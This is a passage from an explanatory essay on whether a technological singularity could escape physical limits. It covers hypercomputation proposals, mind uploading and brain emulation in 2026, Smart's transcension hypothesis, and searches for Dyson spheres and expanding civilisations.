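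Tipler's scenario requires the expansion to reverse, which this formula doesn't predict. It allows the density of dark energy to fall towards zero but never below it, and a spatially flat universe can collapse only if that density becomes negative. Some other models include a negative density. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) finds a 93.8 percent preference for a future change to negative density, which might lead to collapse. That figure assumes the paper's model is right, so it isn't the probability that the universe will collapse. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) fits a model with a hypothetical particle, the axion, in which the universe ends in a big crunch.

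All these forecasts extend curves fitted to past data. *ΛCDM* (2025) points out that, in DESI's best fit, w grows arbitrarily large in the future, and that we would be living at a very special time, shortly after dark energy suddenly appeared and then disappeared. These implications are a good reason to doubt the formula's predictions for the distant future, even if dark energy is changing.

### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

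Some proposals would need only a finite amount of the user's time to achieve hypercomputation, which means computing what no ordinary computer can, such as whether any given program will eventually stop. A Zeno machine would take half a second for its first step, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third and so on, finishing infinitely many steps within a second. It could find out whether a program stops by running all of its steps.

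Physics rules out a machine that completes infinitely many steps in one second by taking half a second for the first step and half as long for each step after that, though mathematics allows it. Under the Margolus-Levitin bound, halving the duration of a step doubles the minimum energy it needs. The machine must also shrink, since signals have less time to cross it. By step 143, which lasts about 9 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the energy needed would be enough to turn a machine that small into a black hole. This is a rough estimate at the edge of known physics, but a machine that stops at any finite step still has infinitely many left.

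Another proposal uses an ordinary computer but relies on time passing differently for its user. General relativity allows Malament–Hogarth space-times, in which a computer can run for ever and a user can receive all its signals within a finite time. The interior of an idealised rotating black hole provides one. The computer stays outside and sends a signal if the program stops, while the user falls in. Before crossing an inner horizon, the user would receive every signal the computer will ever send, so if none had arrived by then, the user would know that the program never stops.

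The signals are also what makes this fail. An endless stream that arrives in a finite time gains energy without limit, and it would destroy the user. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects impose a similar limit in many kinds of space-time. In flat space, a user could gain computing time by accelerating away while the computer coasts to a later meeting point. Accelerating at 1 g for ten years of the user's own time would give the computer about 170 years. But acceleration makes empty space look warm, so a user who can withstand a temperature T for a time τ gains at most a factor α, where

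ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ

This limit is extremely loose. At 300 kelvin it would allow the factor to multiply by e, about 2.7, every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, though that would require an acceleration of about 10²² g. But it rules out an infinite gain for any user who can survive only finite temperatures. Borsten and Kim leave out users made of pure information that travel as light, for whom no time would pass. Even such a user would need a computer that runs forever, and that computer would again face all of Dyson's problems.

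Closed timelike curves, paths through space-time that lead back to their own past, would allow a different method. A program receives a candidate answer from the future and checks it. If the answer is right, the program sends it back in time unchanged. Otherwise, it sends back the next candidate. If a right answer exists, the only consistent history is one in which the program receives a right answer. In *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (2008), Scott Aaronson and John Watrous proved that loops carrying a limited amount of data would make some very hard problems easy but would leave undecidable ones unsolvable. Hypercomputation would need a loop that can carry unlimited data.

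General relativity has solutions with closed timelike curves, but the known ways to create one generally need negative energy or infinitely large objects. Stephen Hawking conjectured in 1992 that quantum effects always prevent the curves from forming. His conjecture is unproven, and there is no evidence that the curves exist.

Quantum computers are the only machines in this group that engineers can build, and they can't perform unlimited computation either. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, give two reasons: a finite space can store only a finite amount of information, and a measurement reveals only a small part of what describes a quantum state. A simpler reason is that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, given enough time and memory, so the same problems are undecidable for both.

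Superintelligence doesn't require hypercomputation, so Grabowska and Gunia go too far when they also infer that quantum computers can't contribute to it. Their more cautious claim, that quantum technology alone won't produce superintelligence, is easier to defend.

### Which proposals remain open

Known physics firmly excludes Zeno machines, although nobody has tried to build one. It also excludes hypercomputation by any kind of quantum computer now under development. The case against black-hole computers is strong but less complete, because it depends on quantum effects in places where no one has measured them. Closed timelike curves remain a possibility only because physicists lack a full theory of quantum gravity.

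Dyson's endless thought is impossible if dark energy is a cosmological constant. If dark energy fades, his scheme becomes an open problem again, and there is no known design for the analogue mind or the unfailing alarm clock it would need. Tipler's version requires dark energy to change in a more specific way, and also depends on unknown physics being favourable in the last 10⁻⁴³ seconds. Creating new universes might offer another escape, but Krauss and Starkman consider that vastly more speculative than anything else they discuss.

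## What transcending the physical world could mean

If physics limits computation, no technology could improve forever within the physical world. Some people conclude that a singularity must eventually leave it. Whether it must depends on what "leave" means, and writers on the subject use such language in at least five senses.

### Five meanings of transcendence

The mildest meaning is going beyond biology. The subtitle of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is *When Humans Transcend Biology*, and many of the limits he wants to escape are limits of the brain. In the first chapter, which The Kurzweil Library reproduces, he writes that the brain's hundred trillion connections all work at once but that human thinking is extremely slow. Electronic replacements for neurons could be much faster, but they would still be physical. A person with a cochlear implant already hears partly through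 a machine.

People might also live as software in simulated worlds. *Celebrating*, an anniversary post about Ray Kurzweil's book, quotes his prediction that there will be no distinction "between physical and virtual reality". That could be true of how things look and feel to the people inside, but the computer running the simulation would still have mass, produce heat and use electricity.

In John Smart's transcension hypothesis, advanced civilisations move into ever smaller and denser forms until they are too small or too dark for anyone to see. They would still be made of matter, so they would not have left the physical world.

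A civilisation could leave the observable universe, disappearing from our view, and carry on in ordinary space. Galaxies do something like this all the time. The accelerating expansion carries them past the cosmic horizon, and nothing special happens to them when they cross it. Leaving through a black hole or into a newly made universe would require unknown physics, but the travellers would still be in some kind of space-time.

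Only escaping physical law would involve anything non-physical, and the phrase can mean two things. The weaker claim is that engineers might find a process that today's physics forbids. Physicists would then conclude that today's laws were wrong and look for better ones. The stronger claim is that something could become exempt from every law, including undiscovered ones. Nobody has described how a machine would bring this about. The machine's final step would be a physical event, and there is no evidence that a physical event can exempt anything from physical law. Someone who believes in immaterial souls could reply that minds were never wholly physical, but in that case minds don't need technology to escape physical law.

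In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that "to transcend" means "to go beyond", and that this doesn't require a dualist view in which spiritual things are outside this world. He says patterns take us beyond the ordinary powers of matter, but he doesn't claim that we can escape physical law.

### The argument from unlimited progress

One argument that a singularity must leave the physical world runs:

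1. Technological progress accelerates without bound.
2. Physical resources are bounded.
3. Unbounded progress needs unbounded resources. (People usually leave this step unstated.)
4. So progress must either stop or leave the physical world.

The conclusion allows either stopping progress or leaving the physical world. Leaving is necessary only if we also assume that progress can't stop, which repeats the first premise.

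That premise has the least support of the three. Every measured trend covers a finite period, and the growth models that reach infinity do so because of an assumed exponent. Even Kurzweil writes that evolution moves towards infinite intelligence without ever reaching it.

The claim that resources are bounded is much safer. They are bounded on any given date, and over all time if dark energy is a cosmological constant. The unstated step is also stronger than it looks, because although better ideas can substitute for energy and materials for a long while, a finite memory can hold only finitely many different discoveries.

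If unbounded progress needs unbounded resources, and physical resources are bounded, then progress is bounded unless there is a way out of the physical world. There is good evidence for physical limits and none for a way out, so the reasonable response is to give up the idea of unbounded progress.

The idea of a singularity barely depends on transcending the physical world. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) defines a singularity strictly, as infinite change in finite time, and thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent one. But he adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the Earth into the best possible computer would reasonably approximate one. Forethought roughly estimates that AI has room to grow by about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth. If six were enough to end human affairs as we know them, the singularity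 would be complete with 17 orders of magnitude of growth still possible.

*Appendix L*, an online essay on Kurzweil, objects, as Baird does, that exponential growth always ends, and gives a nuclear chain reaction as its example. That example also shows that growth can have large effects before it ends. If each round of fissions doubles the last, a reaction that starts with one atom needs about 81 doublings to split a kilogram of uranium. It stops after roughly a millionth of a second, but by then it has released about as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

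### The argument from patterns

A different argument starts from what a mind is. SuperSummary's *The Singularity Is Near*, a study guide, quotes Kurzweil's description of himself as a "patternist", someone who regards patterns of information as the fundamental reality. He thinks of a person as an evolving pattern and not as a particular collection of molecules. There is something to this, since the body replaces many of its molecules within months and nobody thinks that this turns one person into another. From here it seems a short step to the conclusion that minds can do without matter:

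1. A mind is a pattern.
2. A pattern can move from one piece of matter to another.
3. So a mind can leave matter behind.

The last step is mistaken because a pattern that can leave any particular piece of matter can't necessarily leave all of it. A song can move from a vinyl record to a phone, and no single record or phone is essential to it, but nobody can hear the song without some device to play it. Kurzweil himself compares a person to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern stays while the water changes from moment to moment, but it disappears if the stream dries up.

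Read more literally, "fundamental reality" could mean that patterns exist in their own right, as some philosophers believe numbers do. The pattern of every possible mind would then exist already, whether or not anyone built a computer, so uploading would achieve nothing. Such a pattern also wouldn't do anything. Even a perfect brain scan on a disk has no thoughts until a machine runs it, and that machine needs energy and cooling.

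Uploaded minds could use a lot of energy. Kurzweil estimates that an upload detailed enough to preserve a particular person could need up to 10¹⁹ calculations a second. At today's 10¹³ FLOP per joule, and counting one calculation as one FLOP, that would take a megawatt, or 50,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Running uploads of all 8.3 billion people would take 8,300 terawatts, more than 400 times the world's present energy supply. If the power came from fusion on Earth, the waste heat would warm the surface by almost 5 °C. The 200-fold gain in chip efficiency that Epoch AI considers possible would reduce the total to about 42 terawatts, still more than twice what humanity uses now.

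### How mind uploading would work

Mind uploading means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer that then runs it. Neuroscientists more often call it whole brain emulation, which Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish from simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation must also reproduce the causes inside the brain that produce them, down to some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

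Building a brain emulation takes three kinds of work. While the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons and stimulate some of them to see how the others respond. After its death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct the errors, to produce a connectome, a complete map of which neurons connect to which. Finally, modellers turn the map into equations, fit them to the recordings and connect the model to a simulated body with senses and muscles, so that it has something to respond to.

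This method destroys the original brain. Kurzweil hoped that microscopic robots would scan living brains from the inside during the 2020s, and he expected most people to convert gradually, as implants took over more of their thinking. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that the gaps between brain cells are too small for such robots to move through. Whether a successful upload would be the same person is a separate question.

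A connectome doesn't contain everything needed to run a model of a brain. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) compares it to a wiring diagram that shows where each wire goes and how many times it touches its neighbour, but not how strong the signal is or how learning changes it. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that recordings of activity don't fill the gap by themselves, because many different combinations of settings can produce the same activity. They propose training a machine-learning system to predict the behaviour of each part of a neuron from detailed images that also show its molecules. To train it, researchers would have to image and test the same pieces of tissue under many conditions, and no adequate dataset of this kind exists yet.

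### Where brain emulation stands in 2026

This table shows how quickly brain maps become scarce as brains get larger. Most of its figures come from Zanichelli's team.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, in about ten animals | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | Mostly single circuits |
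| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete | Whole brain, with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Almost 10 million neurons of the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | 86 billion simple neurons, with estimated wiring |

The human sample contains about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked only 104 of them. Recording neural activity is further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The nearest attempt reached about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain, with a method too slow to detect individual nerve impulses.

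In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked, cleaned itself and ate, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The virtual fly's brain is a model that Philip Shiu and his colleagues published in 2024. Each neuron adds up incoming current, fires at a threshold and resets. The connections come from a real fly's connectome, but the threshold is the same for every neuron because nobody can measure it in each cell. When the modellers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. They tested such predictions on living flies, and according to Троицкий вариант — Наука, some matched and some didn't.

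Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company connected this model to an existing simulated body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals from the body to the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into commands such as "go forward" or "groom". Controllers that can already produce walking movements carry out the commands. Eon set the links between brain and body by hand, and the model barely learns, if at all. The company writes that its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

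That account is much more careful than the announcement. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the whole brain model without changing the video much. The video is therefore almost no evidence of an upload, but this doesn't show that the brain model is worthless, because Shiu's team had tested it separately. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls on the field to agree on what would count as success.

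Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with 26 billion connections, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that the human model in the table, from Fudan University, ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of normal speed. The researchers estimated its wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The scan was a million times too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the real number of connections.

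The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly. In 2023, a Wellcome Trust report estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would alone cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Asimov Press now estimates that $100 million and five years might be enough to map one, using a gel that swells brain tissue to 20 times its size, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and better tracing software. At that price, about $1.40 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $120 billion. The raw images would fill at least two zettabytes (2 × 10²¹ bytes).

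An Asimov Press essay predicts that the first human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades, while Kurzweil expected uploading technology by 2040. Falling costs make a mouse connectome plausible by then, but they are a weaker reason to expect a working upload. The roundworm's wiring has been public since 1986, yet nobody has faithfully emulated its 302 neurons.

### A society a million times faster

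Hutter imagines that uploading works and a whole society lives as software, then compares what its members (insiders) would experience with what ordinary humans (outsiders) would see. He considers an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, and an outward one, in which computers of fixed quality take over ever more matter. Outsiders could only watch an inward explosion, but an outward one would soon force them to compete for resources with minds they can't match.

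If extra computing power speeds up the insiders and their simulated surroundings equally, the insiders notice nothing, unless they have a window on the outside world. Through it they would see everything slow down. Hutter gives no figures, but at a speed-up of one million the numbers are:

| Event | Time outside | Time inside |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider says one sentence | 10 seconds | 116 days |
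| An insider lives for 80 years | 42 minutes | 80 years |
| The Earth turns once | 1 day | 2,700 years |
| A factory makes a batch of chips | 3 months | 250,000 years |

Outsiders could record the simulated world and play it back slowly, but watching one second of it at a pace they could follow would take more than eleven days. Insiders could slow down to talk to them, although Hutter expects this to stop being worthwhile fairly soon. He also argues from information theory that efficient users of memory compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise. To outsiders, the fast society might eventually look like nothing more than a hot, busy object.

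Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable. Insiders needn't notice one, since a uniform speed-up makes nobody cleverer, and outsiders can't follow what is going on. This conclusion is too strong if the two groups still exchange anything, because outsiders could submit problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as breaking a code. They could see that the code was broken without understanding an insider's reasoning.

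The same speed-up shows how much such a society would depend on the physical world. By their own clocks, its engineers might design a better chip in an afternoon, then wait 250,000 years for a factory to make it. Faster factories would help, but they would still have to move and heat real materials. A signal at the speed of light takes a fifteenth of a second to go halfway round the Earth, which would be 18 hours to the accelerated minds. Even if their computers were as efficient as the human brain, each mind would use 20 megawatts. On today's chips, an upload running at normal speed would need an estimated megawatt, so an accelerated one would need a terawatt, about a twentieth of the world's energy supply.

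### The comparison with religion

Several critics think the hope of transcendence reveals the singularity as a religious idea. The philosopher John Gray, writing in The New York Review of Books, finds close parallels between Kurzweil's ideas and older religious ones. Some versions of Christianity and Platonism held that the essence of a human being is a spark of consciousness in a mortal body, and the Gnostics thought of people as souls condemned to live in a dark material world. Gray sees apocalyptic myth in the idea that a single event is about to interrupt history. He also says that Kurzweil's hope of merging with a self-aware universe appears in many occult writings.

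The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget*, likens books about the singularity in computer science departments to pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops. He also worries that people who want to believe in intelligent machines may lower their standards until the machines seem intelligent. Some admirers also make religious comparisons. Williams (2011), in *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, suggests that if Kurzweil is right, our great-grandchildren will think of his book as we think of the Torah.

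The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are false. Alchemists hoped to turn other metals into gold, often for partly spiritual reasons, and in 1980 physicists did it with a few thousand atoms of bismuth, at enormous expense. Whether this was possible depended on nuclear physics, not on the alchemists' motives. Kurzweil similarly answers his critics by saying that his predictions come from data on computing. Gray's comparison is also inexact, because the Gnostic soul escapes from matter, whereas an uploaded mind would still need physical hardware such as a data centre.

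The comparison is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, because people judge poorly when they strongly want something to be true. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so his date for the singularity is about the latest he could expect to live to without it. The same caution applies to people who expect a catastrophe with no paradise afterward.

*Appendix L* makes a more specific criticism that doesn't depend on any resemblance to religion. Like Hegel and the Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin, Kurzweil treats the history of the cosmos as an orderly process with a destination, much as an acorn grows into an oak. But genes guide an acorn's growth, and no known law of physics guides the development of intelligence in a comparable way.

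## Turning inward or spreading through space

A civilisation that had gone through a singularity would still need somewhere to run its computers. Some writers expect it to shrink into ever denser machines, and others expect it to spread from star to star. Astronomers should be able to see a civilisation that spreads but not one that shrinks, so both sides have to explain the lack of any sign of other civilisations.

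### The case for turning inward

The futurist John Smart set out the inward view in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012). His argument runs:

1. The universe develops as well as evolves. Most of its history is unpredictable, but a few processes lead to the same result everywhere, much as identical twins grow up to look alike.
2. One of these processes pushes intelligence towards computers that need ever less space, time, energy and matter.
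3. The end point of that process is a black hole or something like one.
4. Because the process is developmental, all sufficiently advanced civilisations follow it.
5. So they all end up where we can't see them.

The history of computing supports the second premise, since a phone now does far more than a room full of 1970s electronics. The first and fourth premises rest on an analogy with biology. *Evo Devo Universe?*, an earlier chapter by Smart, contrasts evolution, which is random and divergent, with development, which converges on predictable structures.

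Smart's view fits a scale that the cosmologist John Barrow proposed in 1998, which ranks civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate. They begin with objects of about their own size and work down through genes, molecules, atoms, atomic nuclei and elementary particles to the structure of space and time. Centauri Dreams reports an argument by the philosopher Clément Vidal that there is more to explore at small scales than at large ones. The observable universe is about 27 orders of magnitude larger than a metre, while the Planck length, where present ideas of space probably break down, is about 35 orders of magnitude smaller. But a wider range of lengths does not necessarily provide more resources. An atomic nucleus is 15 orders of magnitude smaller than a metre, and nobody knows of anything in the remaining 20 orders that could store a bit.

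Smart thinks black holes may be ideal for computing, harvesting energy and "forward time travel". Clocks near a black hole run more slowly than clocks far away, so a civilisation there would reach the distant future after experiencing little time. This is standard physics, but it also means the civilisation would do less computing for each year that passes outside.

*The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart, 2021) adds that black-hole-like places might connect advanced civilisations "instantly", letting them compare what they had learned and perhaps make a new universe together. Smart attributes the instant connection to speculation by a few astrophysicists, and no established physics supports it. Black holes do merge, but only if they can reach each other, and the accelerating expansion of space will isolate typical clusters of galaxies in about 120 billion years.

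The idea of making universes builds on a 1992 proposal by the physicist Lee Smolin. He suggested that every black hole produces a new universe with slightly different physical constants, so universes that make many black holes leave the most descendants. Smart proposes that intelligent life helps universes reproduce. More stars become black holes if the maximum mass of a neutron star is low, so Smolin predicted that no neutron star would be heavier than 1.6 times the mass of the Sun. He later raised this limit to about 2. Astronomers have since found several neutron stars close to the higher limit or slightly above it, which makes the proposal hard to reconcile with observations.

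Making a universe on purpose would be harder still. In 1987 Edward Farhi and Alan Guth showed that, under general relativity, a small region could grow into a new universe only if it began as a singularity, which no laboratory could produce. Three years later they and Jemal Guven found that quantum effects might remove the need for a singularity, but the calculation was inconclusive. From outside, the new universe would look like a small black hole, and it would soon lose contact with ours. Its makers would gain no extra computing time unless they could enter it.

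### The case for spreading out

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the power they use. In Carl Sagan's later version of the Kardashev scale, a Type I civilisation uses 10¹⁶ watts, very roughly what a planet can supply, a Type II uses 10²⁶, about the output of a star, and a Type III uses 10³⁶, about that of a galaxy. A formula fills in the gaps:

K = (log₁₀P − 6)/10

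where P is power in watts. Humanity's 19 terawatts give a K of 0.73. Growth of 1 percent a year would take us to Type II in about 2,900 years. Type III would take tens of thousands of years at the very least, because light needs that long to cross the galaxy.

A civilisation could spread through the galaxy by sending out a single probe that mines an asteroid, builds copies of itself and launches them towards other stars. If every probe makes two more and then stops, the 37th generation has 137 billion probes, enough to send one to each star in the Milky Way on the lower estimates. At 1 percent of the speed of light, with a thousand-year stop every ten light years, the probes would cross the galaxy in 20 million years, less than 0.2 percent of the galaxy's age.

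In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) cite earlier work in which two of them found that one solar system has enough resources to launch probes to almost every other solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. A civilisation that starts earlier can also reach more territory. So one expanding civilisation could transform billions of stars even if a million others stayed in their home systems.

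A civilization that used its star's light would be hard to hide. Collectors at room temperature would shed their heat mainly as infrared light with a wavelength of about ten micrometres. From far away, the star would look unusually dim in visible light and unusually bright in infrared.

### Density against heat

A dense computer is much faster at calculations in which each step depends on the last, because signals have less distance to travel. A signal crosses a machine one metre wide in about three nanoseconds. A message would take 326 million years to cross a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies, an example that Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković use.

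A small machine also has less surface from which to radiate heat. A sphere of radius r that gives off power P in cold surroundings settles at a temperature of

T = [P/(4πσr²)]^(1/4)

where σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. Halving the radius raises the temperature by 41 percent. If the shell that would be at 120 °C around the Earth's orbit were only the size of the Earth, it would be at 60,000 kelvin, ten times as hot as the Sun's surface. Erasing a bit would also take about 150 times as much energy, because the Landauer limit rises with temperature. A dense computer therefore has to use much less power or erase very little.

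Large black holes might help, because they are extremely cold. Sandberg and colleagues note that one with a billion times the Sun's mass will stay colder than the cosmic background radiation for another 520 billion years, and a nearby civilisation could in principle dump its heat there. A black hole's temperature falls as its mass grows, and its average density falls even faster. The billion-solar-mass black hole is at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin and has less than 2 percent of the density of water, while the one-kilogram black hole that Lloyd imagined as a computer would be at about 10²³ kelvin. So the coldest black holes are the largest and least dense, whereas miniaturisation leads towards small, dense computers.

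A black hole's capacity for information grows as the square of its mass, so when two equal holes merge, the result can hold nearly twice as many bits as the two could separately. A civilisation that had turned inward would therefore gain capacity by bringing in more matter, which it would have to send machines out to fetch. This physics supports Smart's case for building dense computers, but it gives no reason to stop at one star.

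### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues offer another explanation for the silence, in which advanced civilisations have already spread out and are now asleep. They call this aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation. It requires some civilisations to have matured long before ours, taken over large regions, settled their internal conflicts and kept control of their territory. At least some of them must then choose to wait, and must be nearly invisible while they do.

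A civilization might wait to compute because erasing a bit will take less energy as the universe cools. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, the background radiation will reach its permanent minimum temperature in roughly 1.4 trillion years. A joule would then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does today. Converting the Earth's mass to energy would then allow more erasures than converting the mass of the whole observable universe would now.

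The gain is much smaller in their more realistic example. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, further cooling hardly prevents errors, because quantum tunnelling replaces heat as the main cause of bit flips. The background will reach that temperature in around 270 billion years, when a joule will allow about 300 million times as many erasures as today. A civilisation that slowly used up a supercluster at that temperature could run on the output of a large power station and make 10⁹³ erasures in all.

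Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that none of this is a reason to sleep now. They point out that Sandberg and colleagues assume the disorder from erased bits has to go into the background radiation, when today's universe is full of objects at different temperatures that could absorb it instead. A civilisation uses up negentropy, the gap between a system's actual disorder and the most it could have. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

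Suppose a civilisation has two insulated blocks, each about a kilogram of rock with a heat capacity of 1,000 joules per kelvin, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100. A perfect heat engine between them could power a machine that clears a computer's memory and puts the disorder into the colder block. By the time both blocks reach 250 kelvin, it has erased

1,000 × ln(250²/(400 × 100))/(k ln 2) ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁵ bits

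The background temperature doesn't appear in this calculation, so the civilisation would get the same number in a trillion years.

Waiting matters only once the blocks are equally warm and the sky is the only colder thing left. Bennett and colleagues derive the number of further erasures as

N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (Tᵣ/T − 1 − ln(Tᵣ/T))

where C is the total heat capacity, Tᵣ is the temperature of the blocks and T is that of the sky. This gives 1.8 × 10²⁸ bits today and about 10³⁰ times as many under the coldest possible sky, if the heat capacity stayed the same. So the huge late bonus survives in this model, but a civilisation doesn't lose it by using the first temperature difference at once. Bennett and colleagues add that it could also trap background radiation in insulated boxes and use that as another store. They conclude that it has no reason to wait until it has taken control of all the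 matter it can reach and used up every such difference. Both sides simplify the real background, which has a limited number of photons within reach, and Bennett and colleagues admit that this could undermine both arguments.

The rebuttal is convincing about the present. It also suggests that a patient civilisation should be busy now, because starlight that escapes into space is lost negentropy. Sandberg and colleagues consider this waste tolerable, since a star radiates only about 0.07 percent of its mass over its lifetime. That is reasonable if the civilisation can turn all matter into energy. If it can only fuse nuclei, starlight is roughly a tenth of all the energy it could ever get from the star, and collecting it would make the civilisation visible.

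### Whether everyone would stay at home

If the sky looks empty because of what civilisations choose to do, that explanation has to hold for all of them. Even a faction within one civilisation could be enough to start expansion, since one working probe can make the rest. Suppose each civilisation has an independent 1 percent chance of producing a group that expands. With ten civilisations, there is a 90 percent chance that none expands. With a thousand, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. An empty sky needs a special explanation only if civilisations are common, which is also when universal restraint is least likely.

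Smart calls civilisations that resist transcension "developmental failures". He argues that failures are very rare late in the life of any developing system, so we should expect at most brief broadcasts or subtle engineering in small parts of a few galaxies. He also suggests that advanced civilisations might forbid sending messages or probes on moral grounds, because these would make the civilisations that received them more alike and leave them less to learn from one another when they finally merged.

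Even rare failures can still be dangerous if they can copy themselves. The nearest biological equivalent is cancer, in which a cell escapes the body's controls and keeps dividing. Bodies have evolved many defences against it, yet about two in five Americans are diagnosed with cancer at some point in their lives. Bodies also develop reliably because they inherit genes that worked for their ancestors, and universes would have an equivalent only if something like Smolin's unproven proposal were true. A reader of Smart's 2021 essay asked what evidence there was that "networks" steer evolution in the way he claims, and Smart replied that this might be difficult to answer well today.

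Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation has the same problem, since one unusual civilisation would be enough to invalidate it. They reply that an old civilisation could, before going to sleep, leave machines to stop newcomers from launching self-copying probes, and that we might be living inside its territory. This reply is coherent, but it can't support the hypothesis that civilisations turn purely inward, because a civilisation has to spread through a galaxy before it can guard one.

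### What the silent sky shows

The widest search for Type III civilisations used WISE, an infrared space telescope. In 2015 Roger Griffith and his colleagues reported on about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into waste heat. If those galaxies are typical, fewer than about 3 in 100,000 contain such a civilisation. Fifty galaxies were bright enough in infrared that a civilisation could be turning 50 percent of their starlight into waste heat, although dust warmed by young stars can produce the same glow.

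Moving a whole galaxy would also be easy to see. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation that wanted to save all its mass-energy might move its galaxy to avoid a collision. They calculate that doing so over a billion years would take about 2 × 10⁴¹ watts, the light output of 500 trillion Suns. Nobody has seen this, so any sleeping civilisations nearby probably don't care about saving that much mass-energy.

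Searches around single stars look for Dyson's swarms of collectors, usually called Dyson spheres. In 2024 Project Hephaistos reported seven candidates among about five million stars within 300 parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light years. All were small red stars with unexplained infrared light, matching what collectors at 100 to 275 kelvin would emit if they absorbed 7 to 17 percent of the star's output. In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined these and three similar stars and found them otherwise ordinary. Young stars often have warm dust around them that could produce such light, but the spectra showed no signs of youth, which left most of the infrared light without a clear explanation.

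Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope have since provided an explanation for two candidates, D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also titled *Project Hephaistos*, report that each star lies about one arcsecond from a dusty galaxy far behind it. WISE had blurred each pair into one object because its images at the relevant wavelengths spread a point of light over 6 to 12 arcseconds.

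*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) describes radio sources close to A, B and G, which suggest active galaxies behind those stars too. It also cites an estimate that chance alignments could account for all seven candidates. C and F have no radio source or Webb image to explain them, but given the results for D and E, a background galaxy is by far the most likely explanation.

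These searches have covered only a small part of what could exist. Five million stars are at most about 1 in 20,000 of those in the Milky Way. The project's earlier limits on partial spheres extended to 5,000 parsecs, but Zackrisson and colleagues describe them as relatively weak unless the collectors covered most of the star. The 2024 search also began with stars visible in ordinary light, so it would have missed any star that a complete shell had hidden. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) calculates that Webb could detect complete shells around red dwarfs and white dwarfs within about 100 parsecs. These shells should have unusually smooth spectra, without the features that mineral dust produces.

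The silence is good evidence against a universe in which civilisations are common and even a small fraction of them fill their galaxies with collectors. It doesn't show which part of that picture is wrong. Civilisations may be extremely rare or short-lived, spreading between stars may be harder than it looks, or, as Smart proposes, they may all have turned inward. The sky would look empty in each case, so an empty sky doesn't make Smart's explanation any more likely than the others.

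Smart makes two predictions that could set his hypothesis apart. He expects a civilisation's radio and television leakage to stop reliably as it enters its singularity, and he expects planets with signs of life to be much scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where the older civilisations have already left. Testing the first would require finding many civilisations before they went quiet, and astronomers haven't found any. The second could come true even if his hypothesis is wrong, because exploding stars are more frequent towards the centre of the galaxy and might have made life rarer there.

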